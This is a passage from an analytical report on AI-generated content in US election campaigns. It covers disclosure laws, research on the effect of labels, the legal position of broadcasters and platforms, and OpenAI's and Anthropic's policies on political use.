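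The detector presumably does better on ordinary campaign photographs, but many of the images it flags could still be real. A state agency that used it to look for unlabelled AI content would risk accusing a lot of honest campaigns.

The growth over time is more believable, since the tools' errors should be roughly similar from year to year. The researchers scored each campaign from 0 to 1 by how much of its content appeared to come from AI. The average for state senate candidates rose from 0.024 in 2023 to 0.055 in 2024 and 0.089 in 2025. For state lower house candidates, it rose from 0.055 to 0.057 to 0.076 over the same years. The average for US House candidates more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, to 0.135, but 2025 had only a few special elections. States also hold elections in different years, so some of the change may reflect who was running.

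Almost no one disclosed their use of AI. A search of the website text found one notice, "this website contains content created with artificial intelligence," which didn't indicate which content. Two of the researchers then checked by hand 505 X posts with flagged images and found no disclosure from the campaigns or from X. Even if half of those images were real, about 250 AI images would have gone unlabeled.

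Spending records revealed little more. The researchers matched 129 candidates to reported payments for AI tools, mostly for voter outreach or office work. Their detectors found no AI content from about half of these candidates. A campaign that uses a free chatbot has no payment to report, and one that hires a web designer may not know that the designer used AI.

Most of this non-disclosure was probably legal, because a biography polished by a chatbot is not a deepfake. Gueorguieva and colleagues did not judge whether any campaign had broken a law, and they describe the lack of disclosure as only an early signal of possible non-compliance. They also note that few have complied with earlier disclosure laws on AI and data privacy, so campaigns that ignored this one would not be unusual.

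### Whether the state laws made a difference

The same study compares candidates in states with and without laws on AI election content. The researchers write in the abstract that candidates covered by such laws do not produce measurably less AI content, but in the introduction that they produce modestly less in federal races. The detailed results show no reliable difference overall and a small one for federal candidates:

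| Office | Candidates | Difference in AI content under a law | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal | 817 | −0.035 | −0.064 to −0.005 |
| State | 6,205 | −0.026 | −0.076 to 0.024 |
| Municipal | 144 | +0.010 | −0.061 to 0.081 |
| All offices | 7,175 | −0.018 | −0.059 to 0.023 |

A negative number means less AI content. In every row but the first, the interval includes zero, so the data are compatible with no difference.

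The federal result deserves less weight than its interval suggests. The method compares candidates in a state before and after its law took effect, while allowing for nationwide changes from year to year. But nearly all the federal candidates in the dataset ran in 2024, so few states could have had federal candidates both before and after a new law. The estimate must therefore depend heavily on a few special elections. The researchers got similar results from nine other analyses, but these cannot make up for the shortage of elections. They caution that none of these differences shows that the laws changed anyone's behaviour.

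A simpler comparison in the same paper gives the opposite result. Candidates in states with disclosure laws scored about 6 percent higher for AI content than candidates in states without a law, and those in states with bans scored about 15 percent higher. Legislatures may be more likely to act where campaigns already use AI, since it would be odd if banning deepfakes encouraged its use.

The larger problem is that all these comparisons measure how much AI content campaigns produced, and a disclosure law doesn't require them to produce less. A state where every campaign labelled its AI content could have the same score as a state where none did, so the lack of an overall difference is poor evidence that disclosure laws fail. Finding only one notice across thousands of websites is better evidence, though it too mostly concerns content that the laws don't cover.

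### Why a campaign would rather not say

Campaigns have a good reason not to label AI content, because labels hurt candidates who obey the law, even those whose use of AI misled nobody. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Matthew Dempsey in which voters who saw a disclosure of AI in campaign materials rated the candidates as less authentic and less trustworthy.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, found a similar penalty for campaigns that use chatbots to contact voters. They surveyed 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom. Each participant named a political issue that mattered to them and read about a campaign that took a different position on it. The campaign planned to use either a human campaigner or an AI chatbot to contact people, and aimed either to inform or to persuade them.

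On seven-point scales, participants in both countries rated the chatbot outreach nearly 0.6 points less acceptable than the human outreach. They also judged the organisation behind it about half a point more harshly and were more inclined to avoid future contact from campaigns. Admitting to using a chatbot lowered acceptability about as much as admitting that the campaign wanted to change people's minds. But participants were no less willing to talk to the chatbot, so campaigns may still find an audience despite the dislike.

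Participants in that experiment reacted to a description, without seeing a labelled advertisement or talking to a chatbot. This is fairly similar to learning about AI outreach from the news, but it is a weaker guide to how viewers treat small print at the end of a video.

Voters object even to uses of AI that don't deceive anyone about an opponent. Greenwood reports a poll for the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants in which 95 percent of likely voters said it was unacceptable to fake a video of an opponent saying something they never said, and 84 percent said it was unacceptable for a campaign to generate a voice that sounds like its own candidate. A candidate who has lost their voice and openly uses a synthetic one could therefore face some of the same disapproval as one who fakes a video of an opponent.

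If the law is weakly enforced, a campaign that labels its content loses trust, while one that doesn't usually faces no consequences. Arizona's penalty of $10 a day would hardly change the incentive to stay silent. Under strict enforcement, the loss of trust might deter a committee from making a fake candidate video at all, because it would have to admit the video was fake. That would be a benefit, but it would come from discouraging speech rather than informing voters, which is roughly what the judges in California and Hawaii objected to.

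### Whether viewers believe the label and the video anyway

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an AI model had written the argument, some were told that a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. The arguments moved opinions by almost ten percentage points on average. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how persuasive the arguments were.

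The quality of an argument for paying athletes doesn't depend on who wrote it, so readers have no obvious reason to discard it on learning that a machine did. The force of fabricated footage, however, depends on the event having happened, so a label should weaken a fabricated video of a candidate more than a written argument about taxes.

A label may still not stop a deepfake from influencing voters. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky describe three experiments in which people watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Many participants who were told the video was fake, and believed the warning, still relied on the confession when judging the person's guilt. The experiments involved several hundred people and did not concern election candidates, but Derrick Van Orden's video attributed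 something close to a false confession to Rebecca Cooke.

Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan Media Project, described to Rogelberg the opposite reaction, in which voters decide they can't know what is true and stop believing anything. A label could encourage that by reminding people how much of what they see might be fake.

The label "made with AI" describes how footage was produced, but not whether the events in it happened. Ken Paxton's Senate campaign in Texas ran an advertisement in which an AI-generated James Talarico, his Democratic opponent, wrote in a Bible with a crayon and delivered an invented monologue about God and gender. A viewer who read "made with AI" would know that the scene was computer-generated, but might still think the monologue came from a real speech, since a campaign can use AI to animate words that a candidate did say. A label reading "James Talarico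 never said this" would rule that out.

Many proposals require only the first kind of wording. A bill that Representative Shontel Brown introduced in October 2026 would require altered or simulated video and audio of candidates to carry either an "AI Disclaimer" or a symbol with the letters "AI", similar to the copyright symbol. Such a symbol is quick to read and favours no party, but it would look the same on the Talarico monologue as on a clip in which a candidate used AI to translate their own speech into Spanish.

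A label stating that the depicted event never happened is more useful to voters but harder to administer. The committee behind the candidate video knows that its rival never spoke the words, so it could easily write a truthful label. For the Montana flyers, someone would first have to decide whether drawing a pride flag onto a photograph amounts to claiming that the candidate waved one. The campaign would also be correcting its own advertisement, so it would have every reason to make the label as vague as the law allows.

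Labels on some content can also make the rest look more reliable. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with 5,271 people, some of whom saw warnings on a portion of the false news headlines they were shown. They rated the headlines with warnings as somewhat less accurate, but rated the unmarked ones as more accurate than people who saw no warnings did. The experiment used fact-checkers' warnings rather than AI labels, so the effect on political advertising could be smaller. But 73 percent of known AI advertisements are unlabelled, so a viewer who took a missing label as a sign of real footage would be wrong very often.

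### Warning people before they talk to a chatbot

The warning that Orchinik and Rand tested cut the change in people's attitudes by about half, but it worked differently from an AI label. Participants already knew they were talking to an AI model, and the warning told them that the model might not be impartial.

The warning reduced persuasion by only about two points on a 100-point scale. The reduction was 1.8 points in the experiment on housing policy, which also counted a choice about where to donate $100. It was 3.2 points in the experiment covering fifteen topics, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance on its own. The two results are similar enough that the effect is probably real.

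A similar warning would probably add less to a television advertisement, because most viewers already know that a campaign is trying to win their vote. It seems more useful on a vendor's chatbot, or for someone like Taylor, who asked Claude about the Los Angeles mayoral race and might have assumed it had no slant. Orchinik and Rand caution that warnings may work differently on factual beliefs than on opinions about contested issues. Someone wary of a one-sided argument may still believe a chatbot's made-up claim about how a candidate voted.

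A lesson of this kind has a large legal advantage over a label, because an election office can publish it alongside polling hours without forcing any campaign to say anything, and nobody has to decide which advertisements are deceptive. The judges who struck down the California and Hawaii laws both named public education as an alternative. But a leaflet that arrives weeks before the conversation may not have the same effect.

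### What a lawful and obeyed label could do

If the courts upheld a disclosure law and every campaign followed it, the main gain would be speed, because a label arrives with the advertisement, while a ruling often comes after the vote. The rival in the candidate video would not have to prove that the footage was fake, because the committee would have admitted it. Reporters could repeat the admission without hiring a forensic expert, and voters who care mainly about whether the footage is real could find out from the label.

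A label does not always stay with a video when people share it, as Elon Musk's unlabelled repost of the Kamala Harris parody showed. A law can require people who repost a video to restore its label, but enforcing that means pursuing large numbers of ordinary users, many of whom believe the footage is real.

Labels would also not address most political falsehoods, because people can lie without AI. If a chatbot wrote a leaflet that described a vote that never took place, readers would learn from a label that AI wrote the text, but not that the claim was false.

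A law confined to deepfake advertisements would have mainly affected Republicans in 2026, while one covering every use of AI would have affected the parties more evenly. In the websites, emails and posts that Gueorguieva and colleagues studied, Republican campaigns scored only about 5 percent higher than Democratic ones. The broader law would also put warnings on a lot of harmless content. Neither Rogelberg nor Greenwood reports whether one party labelled its advertisements more often than the other.

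Even a perfectly worded label corrects only the belief that the footage is real. A voter who reads that the rival never praised an income tax increase may still think the rival probably wants one, and a disclosure law does not require the committee to correct that impression.

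## What broadcasters and online platforms may carry, label or refuse

A campaign committee that wants voters to see the candidate video usually needs an outside company to show it. If the committee buys time on a local television station, federal law forbids the station to cut any part of the video, even if its staff know the footage is fake. If the committee buys space on Facebook, Meta can refuse the video, label it or run it without comment. If an independent group buys the television time instead, the station can refuse the video and may have to pay damages if it airs it.

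These results depend on who bought the advertisement and where it runs. How deceptive it is makes almost no difference.

### Why stations must air a candidate's falsehoods

*Candidates for public office*, section 315 of the Communications Act, covers broadcasters and local cable systems. A station that lets one legally qualified candidate use its airtime must offer equal opportunities to every other candidate for that office, and it has "no power of censorship" over what they broadcast. News programmes are exempt. Section 315 does not itself require a station to accept any candidate, but a separate provision lets the FCC revoke the licence of a station that refuses reasonable access to candidates for federal office. A commercial station therefore can't refuse all candidates for Congress to avoid carrying material it may not censor.

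The Supreme Court decided how this applies to lies in *Farmers Union v. WDAY* (1959). A. C. Townley, a candidate for the US Senate in North Dakota, used his time on WDAY to accuse his opponents of conspiring with a farmers' organisation to set up a Communist "Soviet" in the state. The organisation sued Townley and the station for libel. Justice Hugo Black, writing for five justices, held that WDAY had no right to remove the accusation and did not owe damages for airing it.

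Black thought a station would be a poor judge of libel during a campaign. A station that feared damages would cut anything faintly objectionable, and one with political preferences could silence a candidate on the pretext of caution. No court could get the excluded speech on the air before the vote. Ohio's experience with its elections commission later showed that he was right to worry about timing.

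His reasoning is weaker for fabricated footage, which is easier to check. But a station with the power to remove fakes would also have to judge parodies and altered photographs, as in the Montana pride flag example, days before an election and under pressure from lawyers for both sides.

The four dissenters agreed that WDAY could not have cut the speech, but they objected to the immunity because Congress had removed an express immunity from the original 1927 bill and had repeatedly declined to add one since. Black answered that it would be unconscionable to hold a station liable for doing what the law required. That seems fair, though the dissenters probably had the better account of what Congress did. The rival in the candidate video can still sue the committee, but not the station.

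Federal law does more to identify who is behind a political advertisement than to check what it says. Shortly before an election, stations must charge candidates their lowest advertising rate. If a federal candidate's television advertisement mentions an opponent, the candidate gets that rate only if the advertisement shows the candidate's own image for at least four seconds, with a printed statement that the candidate approved it and the candidate's committee paid for it. Stations must also keep a public file of requests for political airtime, including the buyer, the price and the broadcast dates. An opponent can use this file to find out where an advertisement ran and buy time on the same station to answer it.

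### When an outside group buys the time

Section 315 does not protect advertisements by political action committees (PACs) and other groups that a candidate does not control. Stations may refuse them, and Broadcast Law Blog, a site for the industry, warns that stations risk liability if they keep airing one after learning that it is false or defamatory.

The site gives two examples, neither of which involved AI. Donald Trump's campaign sued a station in Rhinelander, Wisconsin, over an advertisement that edited one of his speeches to suggest he had called COVID a hoax. The station argued the edit had not materially changed his meaning, and the case was eventually dismissed. Evan McMullin, an independent Senate candidate in Utah, sued stations that kept airing an edited interview in which he seemed to call all Republicans racist, when he had said that some elements of the party were.

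A station that receives a lawyer's letter about such an advertisement must quickly decide whether to pull it and lose the revenue or run it and risk a lawsuit. Black's fear of excessive caution applies here, because a candidate with aggressive lawyers might get an accurate advertisement pulled.

The no-censorship rule does not apply to cable networks or online services either, according to Broadcast Law Blog's *artificial intelligence in political ads*. Even for stations it has narrow exceptions, such as an advertisement that would itself violate federal criminal law. The main differences are:

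| Where the video runs | Candidate's committee is the buyer | Outside group is the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcast station or local cable system | Cannot censor it; immune from liability | May refuse it; can face a lawsuit |
| Cable network | May refuse it; can face a lawsuit | May refuse it; can face a lawsuit |
| Social media platform | May refuse it; usually immune | May refuse it; usually immune |

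Candidates' own advertisements have the strongest guarantee of airtime even when they are false, which is odd. The best defence of this rule is that voters can punish a candidate whose name and face are on the advertisement, while a group with a bland name can dissolve after the election.

Section 315 also limits the state labelling laws. Most, but not all, exempt broadcasters that cannot legally refuse an advertisement, and some of New York's protection applies only if the company has told advertisers to follow state law. The law firm Dickinson Wright predicts in *AI in Political Advertising* that challenges based on section 315 will undermine the state laws. The prediction is persuasive where a state orders a station to reject or alter a candidate's advertisement, but much less so where the state orders the campaign to add the label, because section 315 restrains only the station.

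### The FCC's proposed AI notice

In July 2024 the FCC proposed a national rule that would have left candidates' advertisements intact. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the rule would have required radio and television stations to ask political advertisers whether their advertisements contained AI-generated content. If an advertisement did, the station would have had to air a notice just before or during it and record the use of AI in the station's political file.

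The commissioners approved the proposal 3–2 on party lines (Communications Daily, *FCC Approves AI Political Ads NPRM on 3-2 Party Line Vote*, 2024). Carr said it echoed an initiative backed by the Democratic National Committee and came "at the eleventh hour" (*Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr, Dissenting*, 2024). The proposal's wording gives little support to the charge of partisanship, since it named no party and covered both candidates and issue groups. The complaint about timing was stronger, because a new federal duty a few weeks before a presidential election would have given stations little time to learn the rules, and any mistakes would have affected real races.

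The rule would also have created an inconsistency between television and social media, where the FCC does not regulate advertisements. Viewers would have heard a notice before the candidate video on television but not before the same video on YouTube, and some might have taken the lack of a notice as a sign that the online copy was real.

*AI in Political Ads Rule Unlikely Before Election* (Neenan, 2024) reports that by October 2024 Carr saw no path to adopting the rule before the election. Carr became the FCC's chairman the following January. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a legal briefing, reports that the FCC had adopted no such rule by the end of June 2026.

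### Why the government cannot order a platform to be balanced

A law like section 315 for social media would probably be unconstitutional. In 2021 Texas barred large platforms from removing, demoting or labelling posts because of their viewpoint, and Florida passed a law with a similar aim. In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the Supreme Court sent the challenges to both laws back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion explained why Texas probably could not enforce its law against the main feeds of Facebook and YouTube.

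Kagan compared a feed to a newspaper's opinion page. Other people write most of the material, but the company decides what to include and how prominently, and those decisions make the result the company's own product. The Court had already held that Florida could not force a newspaper to print a candidate's reply to criticism, and that Massachusetts could not force parade organisers to admit a group whose message they rejected. Texas said it wanted a better balance of opinions, but Kagan answered that a state may not interfere with private speech "to advance its own vision of ideological balance".

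Several kinds of feed may fall outside this reasoning. Kagan set aside feeds whose algorithms respond only to what users do and apply none of the company's own standards. *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* (McBrien, 2024), by a lawyer at the privacy group EPIC, interprets the opinion as signalling protection only for choices that enforce a platform's content rules. The Congressional Research Service also points to an older case that allowed a state to make a shopping centre admit students with petitions. Kagan distinguished that case because the shopping centre was not expressing anything.

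*Moody* concerned feeds rather than paid advertising, but refusing an advertisement under a published policy is protected even on McBrien's narrow reading. Meta could very likely refuse the candidate video, and probably all political advertising.

Broadcasters have less freedom because they use public airwaves under a government licence. In 1969 the Supreme Court allowed the government to impose duties on them that it could not impose on newspapers, mainly because there were too few frequencies for everyone. That reasoning is weaker now that a candidate can reach voters through dozens of channels, and it never fitted cable well, although section 315 covers cable too.

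### How Section 230 defeated AB 2655

Whereas Texas ordered platforms to keep posts up, California's AB 2655 would have made large platforms remove deepfakes of political candidates that users reported close to an election, according to *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (Spoto, 2025). The law also covered deceptive content about election officials and elected officers. X Corp. and the video platform Rumble sued, as did Christopher Kohls and The Babylon Bee, who were also challenging AB 2839 in the same litigation.

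The platforms won under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. Its central provision bars anyone from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided, and another part blocks conflicting state laws. A newspaper that prints a defamatory letter can be liable along with the letter's author, but Facebook normally can't be liable for a user's post. Section 230 also protects services that remove material in good faith, so a platform doesn't lose its immunity by moderating.

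AB 2655 would have penalised a platform for leaving up content a user made. Deciding whether to keep or withdraw a post is a publisher's job, so a penalty for deciding wrongly treats the platform as a publisher. California's lawyer argued that the law reached beyond publishers. Judge Mendez replied that it punished platforms for something "they're clearly protected" in doing, and that no part of the statute could be saved (Courthouse News, *Federal judge rebukes California laws targeting misinformation*, 2025).

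The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) stopped California from enforcing AB 2655 against X and Rumble but did not decide the First Amendment claims. Eight days later, in the court's *Stipulation and Order Regarding AB 2655 Enforcement* (2025), the state agreed not to enforce the law against any online service that Section 230 covers, including Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, unless an appeals court vacates the judgment.

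Congress could amend Section 230 to allow laws like AB 2655. The state would then have trouble with the First Amendment question, since *Moody* protects a platform's decision to leave a post up as well as a decision to remove one.

Platforms benefit from two arguments that are hard to reconcile. In *Moody*, their trade associations argued that a feed is the company's own expression. In the AB 2655 case, X's lawyer stressed that nobody had accused X of creating content. In August 2024, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia did not let TikTok benefit from both. It held that TikTok's recommendation of a dangerous "challenge" video to a ten-year-old was TikTok's own speech, so Section 230 did not protect it.

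The two positions are largely compatible. A bookshop can express something through its selection without having written the books, and Congress may protect it from lawsuits over their contents. But the Constitution does not require that protection, at least for a platform that promotes a defamatory deepfake it knows is false. Section 230 covers only information from someone else, so it might not protect a platform whose own AI tool generated the deepfake.

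Section 230 immunity does not spare platforms the whole cost of a lawsuit either. In *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (Nguyen, 2026), which did not concern election deepfakes, the court dismissed Meta's immediate appeal of a trial judge's decision to reject parts of its Section 230 defence. A platform in that position may have to litigate the whole case before an appeals court hears its argument.

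### What the platforms have chosen to do

With the government mostly unable to order them either way, the large platforms have settled on quite different rules.

Meta accepts political advertising in the United States and requires advertisers to disclose AI use in advertisements about elections, politics or social issues "in certain cases", according to Meta (2026). When Meta announced the policy in 2023, those cases included realistic footage of a real person saying or doing something they had not, which describes the candidate video. *Ads about Social Issues, Elections or Politics* states that Meta rejects advertisements that lack a required disclosure and may penalise advertisers who repeatedly fail to disclose.

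Since 1 June 2026, Meta has also tried to detect the use of other companies' AI tools automatically. When it does, it puts an "AI Info" label in a panel behind a three-dot menu, which few people scrolling past an advertisement will open.

Until 2025, Meta paid outside fact-checkers to review posts in the United States, though it exempted politicians' own posts and advertisements. It then replaced the programme with notes written by users. The change had limited effect on the candidate video, because the old exemption would have covered a candidate's advertisement.

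Google also sells political advertising in the United States and since 2023 has made election advertisers disclose synthetic content that misrepresents real people or events. Bernard (2026) reports in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* that YouTube, which Google owns, has opened its likeness detection tool to politicians. The tool searches for AI-made copies of a participant's face, and the participant can then ask YouTube to take a video down. This would help the rival in the candidate video much sooner than a defamation suit. But like laws that let only the depicted candidate sue, it will do little about flattering fakes.

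TikTok and X, then called Twitter, both banned paid political advertising in 2019. X lifted its ban in 2023, after Elon Musk bought the company. It relies heavily on Community Notes to correct posts. X had a rule against deceptive synthetic media in July 2024, when Musk shared the unlabelled parody of Kamala Harris, but the post stayed up.

A ban on paid political advertising is the simplest of these rules to apply evenly, since the platform only has to decide whether an advertisement is political. However, it does not cover ordinary posts, such as Derrick Van Orden's fake video of Rebecca Cooke. A supporter with a large following can spread a deepfake as widely as paid advertising would.

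### Errors and differences between the parties

No platform appears to have published how often it misses deceptive AI advertisements in American elections or wrongly rejects honest ones. In August 2026 the office of Rep. Kevin Mullin (2026), a California Democrat, wrote to Meta that deepfakes of midterm candidates were "circulating as standard campaign content", citing Senate races in Texas and Georgia. A complaint like this can show that some deepfakes got past the rules, but not what share did.

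Even deciding whether an advertisement is political has proved hard. In a 2022 study, Victor Le Pochat, Laura Edelson and colleagues examined 33.8 million Facebook advertisements. Worldwide, among advertisements that advertisers had not declared as political, Facebook missed 61 percent more political ones than it caught. In the United States, 55 percent of those it flagged as political were not. Facebook's software has surely improved since, but deception is harder to detect than political content.

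The best evidence on party differences comes from ordinary accounts rather than advertisers. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues followed 9,000 politically active Twitter users from the 2020 election. Users who had shared a pro-Trump hashtag were 4.4 times as likely to be suspended later as those who had shared a pro-Biden one. They had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites, even when only Republicans rated the sites.

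A platform that applied a neutral rule against misinformation perfectly would therefore have suspended more Trump supporters. The study doesn't rule out that Twitter was also biased. As with the rulings in South Australia, a raw count of suspensions can't show whether it was.

### How heavy duties drove platforms out of political advertising

The European Union regulates the sellers of political advertising. Its regulation, which has applied in full since October 2025, requires each political advertisement to carry a label identifying it as political and naming its sponsor and the election it concerns. The advertisement must also come with information about how much the sponsor paid and whether the advertisement was targeted at particular groups. The regulation also restricts the use of personal data for targeting. Fines can reach 6 percent of a company's annual turnover.

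Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political advertising in the EU before the regulation took effect, and Meta followed in July 2025. Google objected that the definition of political advertising was too broad to apply reliably, and Meta called the requirements unworkable. They may have exaggerated the difficulty, but they had a clear financial incentive to withdraw, because political advertising brings in a small part of either company's revenue and misclassifying one campaign could cost more than that advertising was worth.

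The regulation does not require political advertisements to be true, so a correctly labelled version of the candidate video could have complied with it. However, Facebook no longer runs such videos as advertisements in Europe, whether they are honest or deceptive. Candidates can still post for free, which helps those who already have followers. Unknown challengers who used to reach local voters for a few hundred euros have probably lost the most.

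Something similar has happened on a smaller scale in the US state of Washington, which requires companies that sell political advertising to disclose detailed records about it. Meta does not accept advertisements about the state's own elections. Laws meant to improve the labelling of online political advertising could lead platforms to stop carrying it.

### Censorship by companies

Conservatives have long accused platforms of using their rules to suppress conservative views. When Texas's governor signed the law at issue in *Moody*, he described a "dangerous movement" to silence conservatives. On this view, a company that decides which candidates may advertise to most of the country has a censor's power and should have the obligations that come with it.

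The usual reply is that the First Amendment restrains the government and that a platform's choices are protected speech. This is a good argument against Texas's law, but it does not rebut the accusation of bias. *Moody* protects a platform's choices whether they are fair or unfair, much as it protects a partisan newspaper's, so someone could accept all of Kagan's opinion and still think that Meta treats one party worse.

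The more serious part of the complaint is about the platforms' size. A candidate turned away by one newspaper can go to another, but one turned away by Meta loses both Facebook and Instagram. The Supreme Court heard much the same argument about newspaper monopolies in the Florida case and rejected it. Kagan pointed to competition law as a permissible way to widen access to information. Competition law works slowly, but it doesn't require an official to decide which candidate deserved more attention.

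Texas's law and AB 2655 would both have replaced a company's judgement about political content with a state's, although the first was meant to protect posts that conservatives feared losing and the second to remove posts that Democrats feared. Anyone who wants the courts to reject one law for overriding a company's judgement should be uneasy about the other.

### Whether the channels are even-handed

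Under section 315, nobody decides whether a candidate's television advertisement is false. This is the section's greatest strength, because a station owner who supports one candidate cannot quietly weaken the other's message. On an online platform, employees and software make that decision under rules the company can change at any time, and the platform's owner may favour a candidate. Elon Musk, who controls X, spent more than $250 million in support of Donald Trump's 2024 campaign. Few people would accept an election commissioner who had done the same, though Musk's spending does not prove that X favours Republicans.

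The rules mostly name no party, but neutral wording can still divide the parties, as it has in section 315. The section gives candidates an advertising discount, and Broadcast Law Blog's *Political Broadcasting* describes a perception that Democratic candidates raise much more through their own committees, while Republicans tend to raise more through party committees. In March 2026 the FCC's Media Bureau extended the discount to party advertisements that a federal candidate had authorised. Democratic candidates challenged the extension without success before the election. In October the Republican National Committee sued the FCC, arguing that giving candidates a better price than parties is unconstitutional.

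Outsiders can check a station's conduct better than a platform's, because the station's public file records whether it accepted or rejected each request for airtime. A fair test of a platform's conduct would need the rejected advertisements as well as the published ones, sorted by party and by reason for rejection.

Decisions by broadcasters and platforms about political content are almost always hard to challenge. A candidate can complain to the FCC if a station refuses an advertisement, but an outside group usually has no right to the airtime. If Meta rejects an advertisement, the advertiser can ask for another review, but under *Moody* a court is unlikely to order the company to run it. If Meta leaves the candidate video up, Section 230 will usually prevent the rival in it from holding the company responsible, before or after the vote.

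## What AI companies forbid their models to do in politics

The First Amendment allows an AI company to refuse to make a deepfake, whereas a station or platform can refuse only one that already exists. An AI company's refusal policy includes its rules on which political requests its models will not carry out, and the training and monitoring that support those rules.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published detailed refusal policies. OpenAI forbids mass-produced campaign messages whether or not they are true, while Anthropic forbids deceptive ones and treats ordinary campaign writing as legitimate.

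### OpenAI's limit on scale

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version that took effect on 20 November, prohibit use for political campaigning, lobbying, election interference or "demobilization", which means discouraging people from voting. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* limits "political campaigning" to scaled campaign messaging, the company's term for mass-produced or automatically distributed content for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, so the campaigning ban doesn't stop a candidate from polishing a speech with ChatGPT. The ban covers both direct and implied advocacy and applies to every user, not only campaigns.

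A campaign may use ChatGPT to summarise polls, plan events or draft a speech that a person will deliver. The campaign may not use ChatGPT to produce campaign emails and texts, run a chatbot that talks to voters, or work out which voters should get which message. Individualised messages are forbidden even if a staff member reads each one before it goes out.

The advantage of this rule is that OpenAI doesn't have to decide whether a rival really voted for a tax increase. The robocall law has the same advantage.

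OpenAI's rule hurts honest campaigns. A school board candidate who wants to send 2,000 parents an accurate account of her record gets the same refusal as a committee that invents votes. Rich campaigns can hire writers instead, so the rule probably hurts small campaigns most. OpenAI justifies the limits by saying they give the public and governments "more time to adapt to AI". That is a reasonable argument for a temporary rule, but OpenAI has set no end date.

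The rule also takes more judgement to apply than it seems. A message about hospital queues that names no candidate might still be implied advocacy, and Facebook's record of misidentifying political advertisements suggests software will get many of these cases wrong. It is unclear, too, what counts as scale. OpenAI allows campaigns "everyday writing" but lists posts and comments among the things they may not create. A volunteer who wants help with one post about a candidate is probably within the rules, though the list leaves some doubt.

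OpenAI does address truth in separate rules that ban deceit, defamation and impersonation, as well as using a person's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". The likeness rule would cover the candidate video even if the committee made only one copy and showed it to ten people. The rule is also easy to apply here because the rival obviously did not consent.

### Anthropic's limit on deception

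Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in force since 12 November 2026, bars users from generating "false or misleading information in political and electoral contexts", including about candidates, parties, policies and voting procedures. It also bars fabricated statements by real candidates, undisclosed synthetic media, networks of fake accounts or news sites, and mass automated messages to voters that conceal their artificial origin. The policy allows impersonation in clearly disclosed parody.

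Claude does not generate images, video or audio, so the committee could not use it to make the candidate video. The committee could ask Claude to write the script, but the policy forbids this use because the script would attribute invented words to a real candidate.

The table shows how both companies' written rules apply to requests a campaign might make. The models may sometimes refuse requests the rules allow or carry out requests the rules forbid.

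| Request | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| A speech on taxes for the candidate to deliver | Allows | Allows |
| Accurate campaign emails to 10,000 voters | Forbids | Allows, if they do not conceal that AI produced them |
| A campaign chatbot that answers voters' questions | Forbids | Allows, if it discloses that it is AI and does not mislead |
| Choosing which voters should get a message about taxes | Forbids | No longer expressly forbids |
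| A fake endorsement from a retired general | Forbids | Forbids |
| A notice with the wrong election date | Forbids | Forbids |

On paper, Anthropic's ban on false political information is wider than the state laws that American courts struck down. Unlike Ohio's and Minnesota's laws, it doesn't require the falsehood to be knowing or reckless, and unlike South Australia's, it doesn't require the falsehood to be material. American courts would almost certainly strike down the same ban if a legislature enacted it.

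Anthropic is free to adopt such a rule, but it would face the same difficulty as Ohio's commissioners. Suppose an anti-abortion group asks Claude for a leaflet saying that a congressman who supported the Affordable Care Act voted for taxpayer-funded abortion. If Claude refuses, it takes the congressman's side in a national argument, but if it writes the leaflet, he can accuse Anthropic of helping to spread a lie.

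A campaign that never meant to lie could also break the rule if its vendor tunes a chatbot for persuasion and that makes it less accurate. OpenAI would not let the vendor build the chatbot at all.

### How the rules changed

Both companies started with broad bans. OpenAI's rules of March 2023 prohibited campaign use except by "grassroots advocacy campaigns", according to Engadget's *ChatGPT is easily exploited for political messaging despite OpenAI's policies*. The ban covered high-volume campaign material, messages aimed at particular demographics, and campaign chatbots.

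Even then, scale was the main concern. According to a post on OpenAI's user forum, *Clarification regarding political/electoral use of GPT products*, an earlier version of the rules had listed fundraising emails as a prohibited use. The post quotes Kim Malfacini, who helped write the rules, telling The New York Times that campaigns could use the tools and that "it's the scaled use that we are trying to disallow here." OpenAI revised its wording after the newspaper contacted the company.

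OpenAI's usage policy has remained broader than the company's explanations of it. In June 2026, Bernard pointed out that the policy banned any use for political campaigning, while OpenAI's election statement banned only scaled messaging. The definition in *Political Campaigning Restrictions* reconciles the two, but a campaign volunteer who reads only the usage policy would still think they couldn't use ChatGPT for campaign work.

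Anthropic first tightened its rules and then loosened them. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) barred businesses from creating targeted election campaigns and from political advocacy or lobbying. Its *Usage Policy* (2024) barred all users from promoting "a particular political candidate, party, issue or position". Taken literally, that would have stopped a student from getting help with a letter supporting a bicycle lane.

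In its *Usage policy update* (2025), Anthropic narrowed its blanket ban to uses that were deceptive or disruptive or that targeted voters. It explained that users had found the original ban an obstacle to policy research, civic education and political writing.

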